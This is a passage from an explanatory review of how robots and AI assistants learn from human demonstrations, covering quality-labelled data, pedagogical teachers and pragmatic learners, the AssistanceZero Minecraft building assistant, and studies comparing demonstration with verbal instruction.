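Ai and colleagues deal with uneven recordings by labelling them. Each recording has a label for its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and annotators mark the stretches where the robot made a mistake. The model learns how the labels relate to the movements. People using the robot can then ask for a fast, high-quality performance without mistakes. A slow, roundabout lesson can therefore stay in the data without making the robot slow when someone asks it to be quick.

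In tests of three robot models, *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) found that training with quality labels for whole demonstrations gave a higher average success rate than plain cloning. Another option is to remove poor demonstrations. Even a small share of them can do disproportionate damage when engineers use them to adapt a trained robot, so *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes ranking demonstrations automatically by their mix of slow and rapid movement.

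These labels work for cloning, but they don't distinguish a deliberate detour from a clumsy one. For a robot that infers reward, filtering by efficiency could remove the most useful demonstrations, since Ho and colleagues found that standard IRL learned more from people showing a task than from people just doing it. A data set meant for both kinds of learner should also record whether the demonstrators thought they were teaching or just doing the task. Recording their instructions would help, but some of the people asked to teach in the tile experiment behaved more as if they were just doing the task.

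### Artificial teachers and learners with many goals

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained both the teacher and the learner by reinforcement learning. Each was a simulated robot arm with three coloured blocks and 35 possible goals, such as stacking the blocks or putting two of them close together. The learner had to infer the goal of each demonstration, and the teacher told it whether its guess was right.

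The same movement can often serve two goals. Suppose the red and green blocks are already together and the blue one is further away. Moving blue next to red achieves "blue close to red", but it can also bring all three blocks together. The ordinary teacher, which had only learned to reach its goals, gave the same demonstration for both goals. The pedagogical teacher had also received a bonus in training whenever it could infer its own goal from its successful movements. To show "blue close to red", it moved the red block to the blue one, away from green. In 500 situations where two goals could be confused, the ordinary teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the pedagogical teacher.

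The pragmatic learner earned the same kind of bonus while practising. Unlike Milli and Dragan's pragmatic learner, it did not assume that the teacher was trying to inform it. Adding the bonus to one player at a time shows what each contributed.

| Who had the bonus | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Goals inferred, 1,000 per goal | Goals reached, 1,000 per goal |
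|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Teacher only | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Learner only | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Both | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the learner's bonus helped more than the teacher's. With 1,000, the learner's bonus alone hardly improved inference, but clearer demonstrations still did. Even 100 per goal means 3,500 demonstrations for 35 goals, far more than most people would give a household robot.

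Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also found that cloning can interfere with inference. Their learner inferred the teacher's goal by calculating how likely it would be to make the demonstrated movements itself if it had each possible goal. When they added cloning to its training, its inferences fell from 69.2 per cent correct to 2.3 per cent, no better than guessing among 35 goals, though it still reached 52.5 per cent of the goals. Cloning had changed the probabilities of the learner's own actions, which were its only means of interpreting the teacher. This result applies to one way of combining the two methods, and a learner with a separate model of the teacher would not necessarily fail in the same way.

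Unlike the communicative teacher in a CIRL game, the pedagogical teacher has no model of the learner. It tests its demonstrations on itself, so they suit a learner that draws the same conclusions from them as the teacher does.

### An assistant that helps to build a house

In the Minecraft game of *AssistanceZero*, a person teaches an assistant only by building a house. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid of blocks, and θ is the design of the finished house. An action earns a point if it brings the building one block closer to that design and loses a point if it takes the building further away.

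The researchers first needed a simulated person to train the assistant with. They recorded five people building 18 houses, half alone and half with a human helper, and compared eight models. In the table, a lower prediction error means the model better predicted what people building alone did next.

| Simulated builder | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
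| Reward-maximising, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of all the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation of all the recordings, with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first model, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, predicted real builders least accurately. Assistants trained with either of the reward-maximising models also did worst when paired with the other simulated builders. The researchers chose the last model because it predicted people well and built at about their speed.

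Standard reinforcement learning failed to produce a useful assistant. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after changes to the rewards and the training, it built only 7 per cent of the house. The new algorithm learns to predict the design separately from choosing what to do. Working with a builder that only imitated people, its assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

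The new method was similarly useful with the chosen builder, which also planned, whereas an assistant trained to imitate the human helper placed only 3 per cent of the house. Sixteen people then built the same house five times: once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than alone.

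None of this isolates the effect of communicative demonstration, because the chosen human model doesn't account for the assistant's beliefs when it plans. It plans as if the assistant will do nothing, much like an expert in the CIRL game. The study also doesn't compare builders who try to inform the assistant with builders who don't.

The assistant's response to corrections also doesn't show whether it interprets them as teaching. Breaking a misplaced block earns a point, so a person who wasn't trying to teach would do it too, and a literal learner could infer from it which other blocks were wrong.

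The recordings provide weak evidence that people build differently with a helper. A model trained on the nine houses built with a helper predicted people with a helper better than a model trained on the nine solo houses did (an error of 2.06 against 2.15). The two models predicted people building alone about equally well. The difference might reflect teaching, but it might also arise because a helper changes what is left to build.

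### Can the teacher ignore what the learner believes?

*AssistanceZero* defines the human's policy as depending only on the current state and θ, and cites Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. The 2016 paper doesn't show this, because the optimal policy pair in its Corollary 1 also depends on the learner's belief, which in general can't be left out.

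Suppose a teacher wants one of four objects and has only two different gestures. Nothing in the room changes until the learner fetches something, and each turn of waiting loses a little reward. If the teacher takes the learner's belief into account, she needs two turns. Her first gesture narrows the choice to two objects, and her second picks one of them. If her gesture can depend only on the room and on what she wants, she has to repeat the same gesture or choose at random, so two turns no longer guarantee that the learner knows which object she wants.

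The error does not undermine the experiments, which trained each assistant to respond to a fixed human model. In practice, a model with a memory of earlier events also predicted people better than one without. But the simplified definition rules out a teacher who chooses her next lesson based on what the assistant has already understood.

That omission could matter if the method is applied to chat assistants, as the researchers hope. They suggest treating each message as an action and having a language model play a user who has a particular task. Such training would reward an assistant for asking about an unclear request. How well the assistant learned to interpret a user's hints would depend on whether the simulated user gave hints as people do.

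### Why not just say what you want?

A person who wants a plate can ask for one instead of demonstrating. The game allows this because speaking is an action too, though an expert who acted as if she were alone would have no reason to speak. The practical question is whether words or demonstrations convey more information.

In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had 164 pairs of people play ten rounds of a game in which the learner had eight seconds to collect valuable objects. Only the teacher could see the objects' values, which depended on shape and colour. After each round, some teachers sent the learner messages, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. In half of the conditions, the shapes and colours were hidden from the teacher so that the two players no longer perceived the same things. The highest possible score was 186.

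| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages didn't raise the average score when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. These teachers could only write things like "top left corner is the best", which was little help in the next round. Demonstrations worked equally well in both conditions, because the learner could see which shapes and colours the teacher had picked.

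When both players saw the same things, demonstrations and messages led to similar scores, but learners came away knowing different things. Those who watched demonstrations tended to learn that circles were good. Only those who received messages from a teacher with the full view gave enough weight to the most valuable colour of circle.

A larger study with the same main title, *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), varied the rule's complexity. In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, language conveyed the rule better overall, and its advantage grew as the rule became more complex. People who learned from demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, hiding the objects' features from the teacher again severely impaired teaching by language but not by demonstration.

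Both studies also provide evidence about how people demonstrate. In the 2020 game, the teacher's own score didn't count, though the learner could see it, so a teacher could have picked up a single object to show exactly what it was worth. Most played for the highest score instead, and Sumers and colleagues found no clear teaching strategy in the other rounds. In the second experiment of 2023, 75 per cent of demonstrations achieved the maximum score. In the tile experiment, by contrast, people took detours, but a few extra steps carried no penalty and there was no time limit. With only eight seconds, efficient play may have been a good lesson as well as an easy one, so these results don't show that people had stopped trying to teach, but they do show that an intention to teach is often not visible in the demonstration.

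Some things are also hard to put into words. *Physical AI* gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Ai and colleagues note that "open the fridge door" leaves out how to hold the handle, so their robot can also accept a picture of the intended result. Words still helped when people talked the robot through unfamiliar tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and the researchers could use that coaching to train it to do the whole task without help.

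People seem to expect to teach robots through a mixture of methods. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorted people's ideas for teaching a robot into five groups: judging its behaviour, correcting it, demonstrating, explaining, and standing back to watch.

*CIVIL* (2025) combines demonstration with explanation to teach a robot arm to make coffee. The demonstration shows the arm what to do, while spoken instructions and physical markers on objects such as the cup indicate what the person was paying attention to. Without these cues, if a bowl always stands to the left of the cup, the robot may learn to go beside the bowl instead of to the cup. A teacher who could only demonstrate would have to think of moving the bowl between demonstrations to prevent this.
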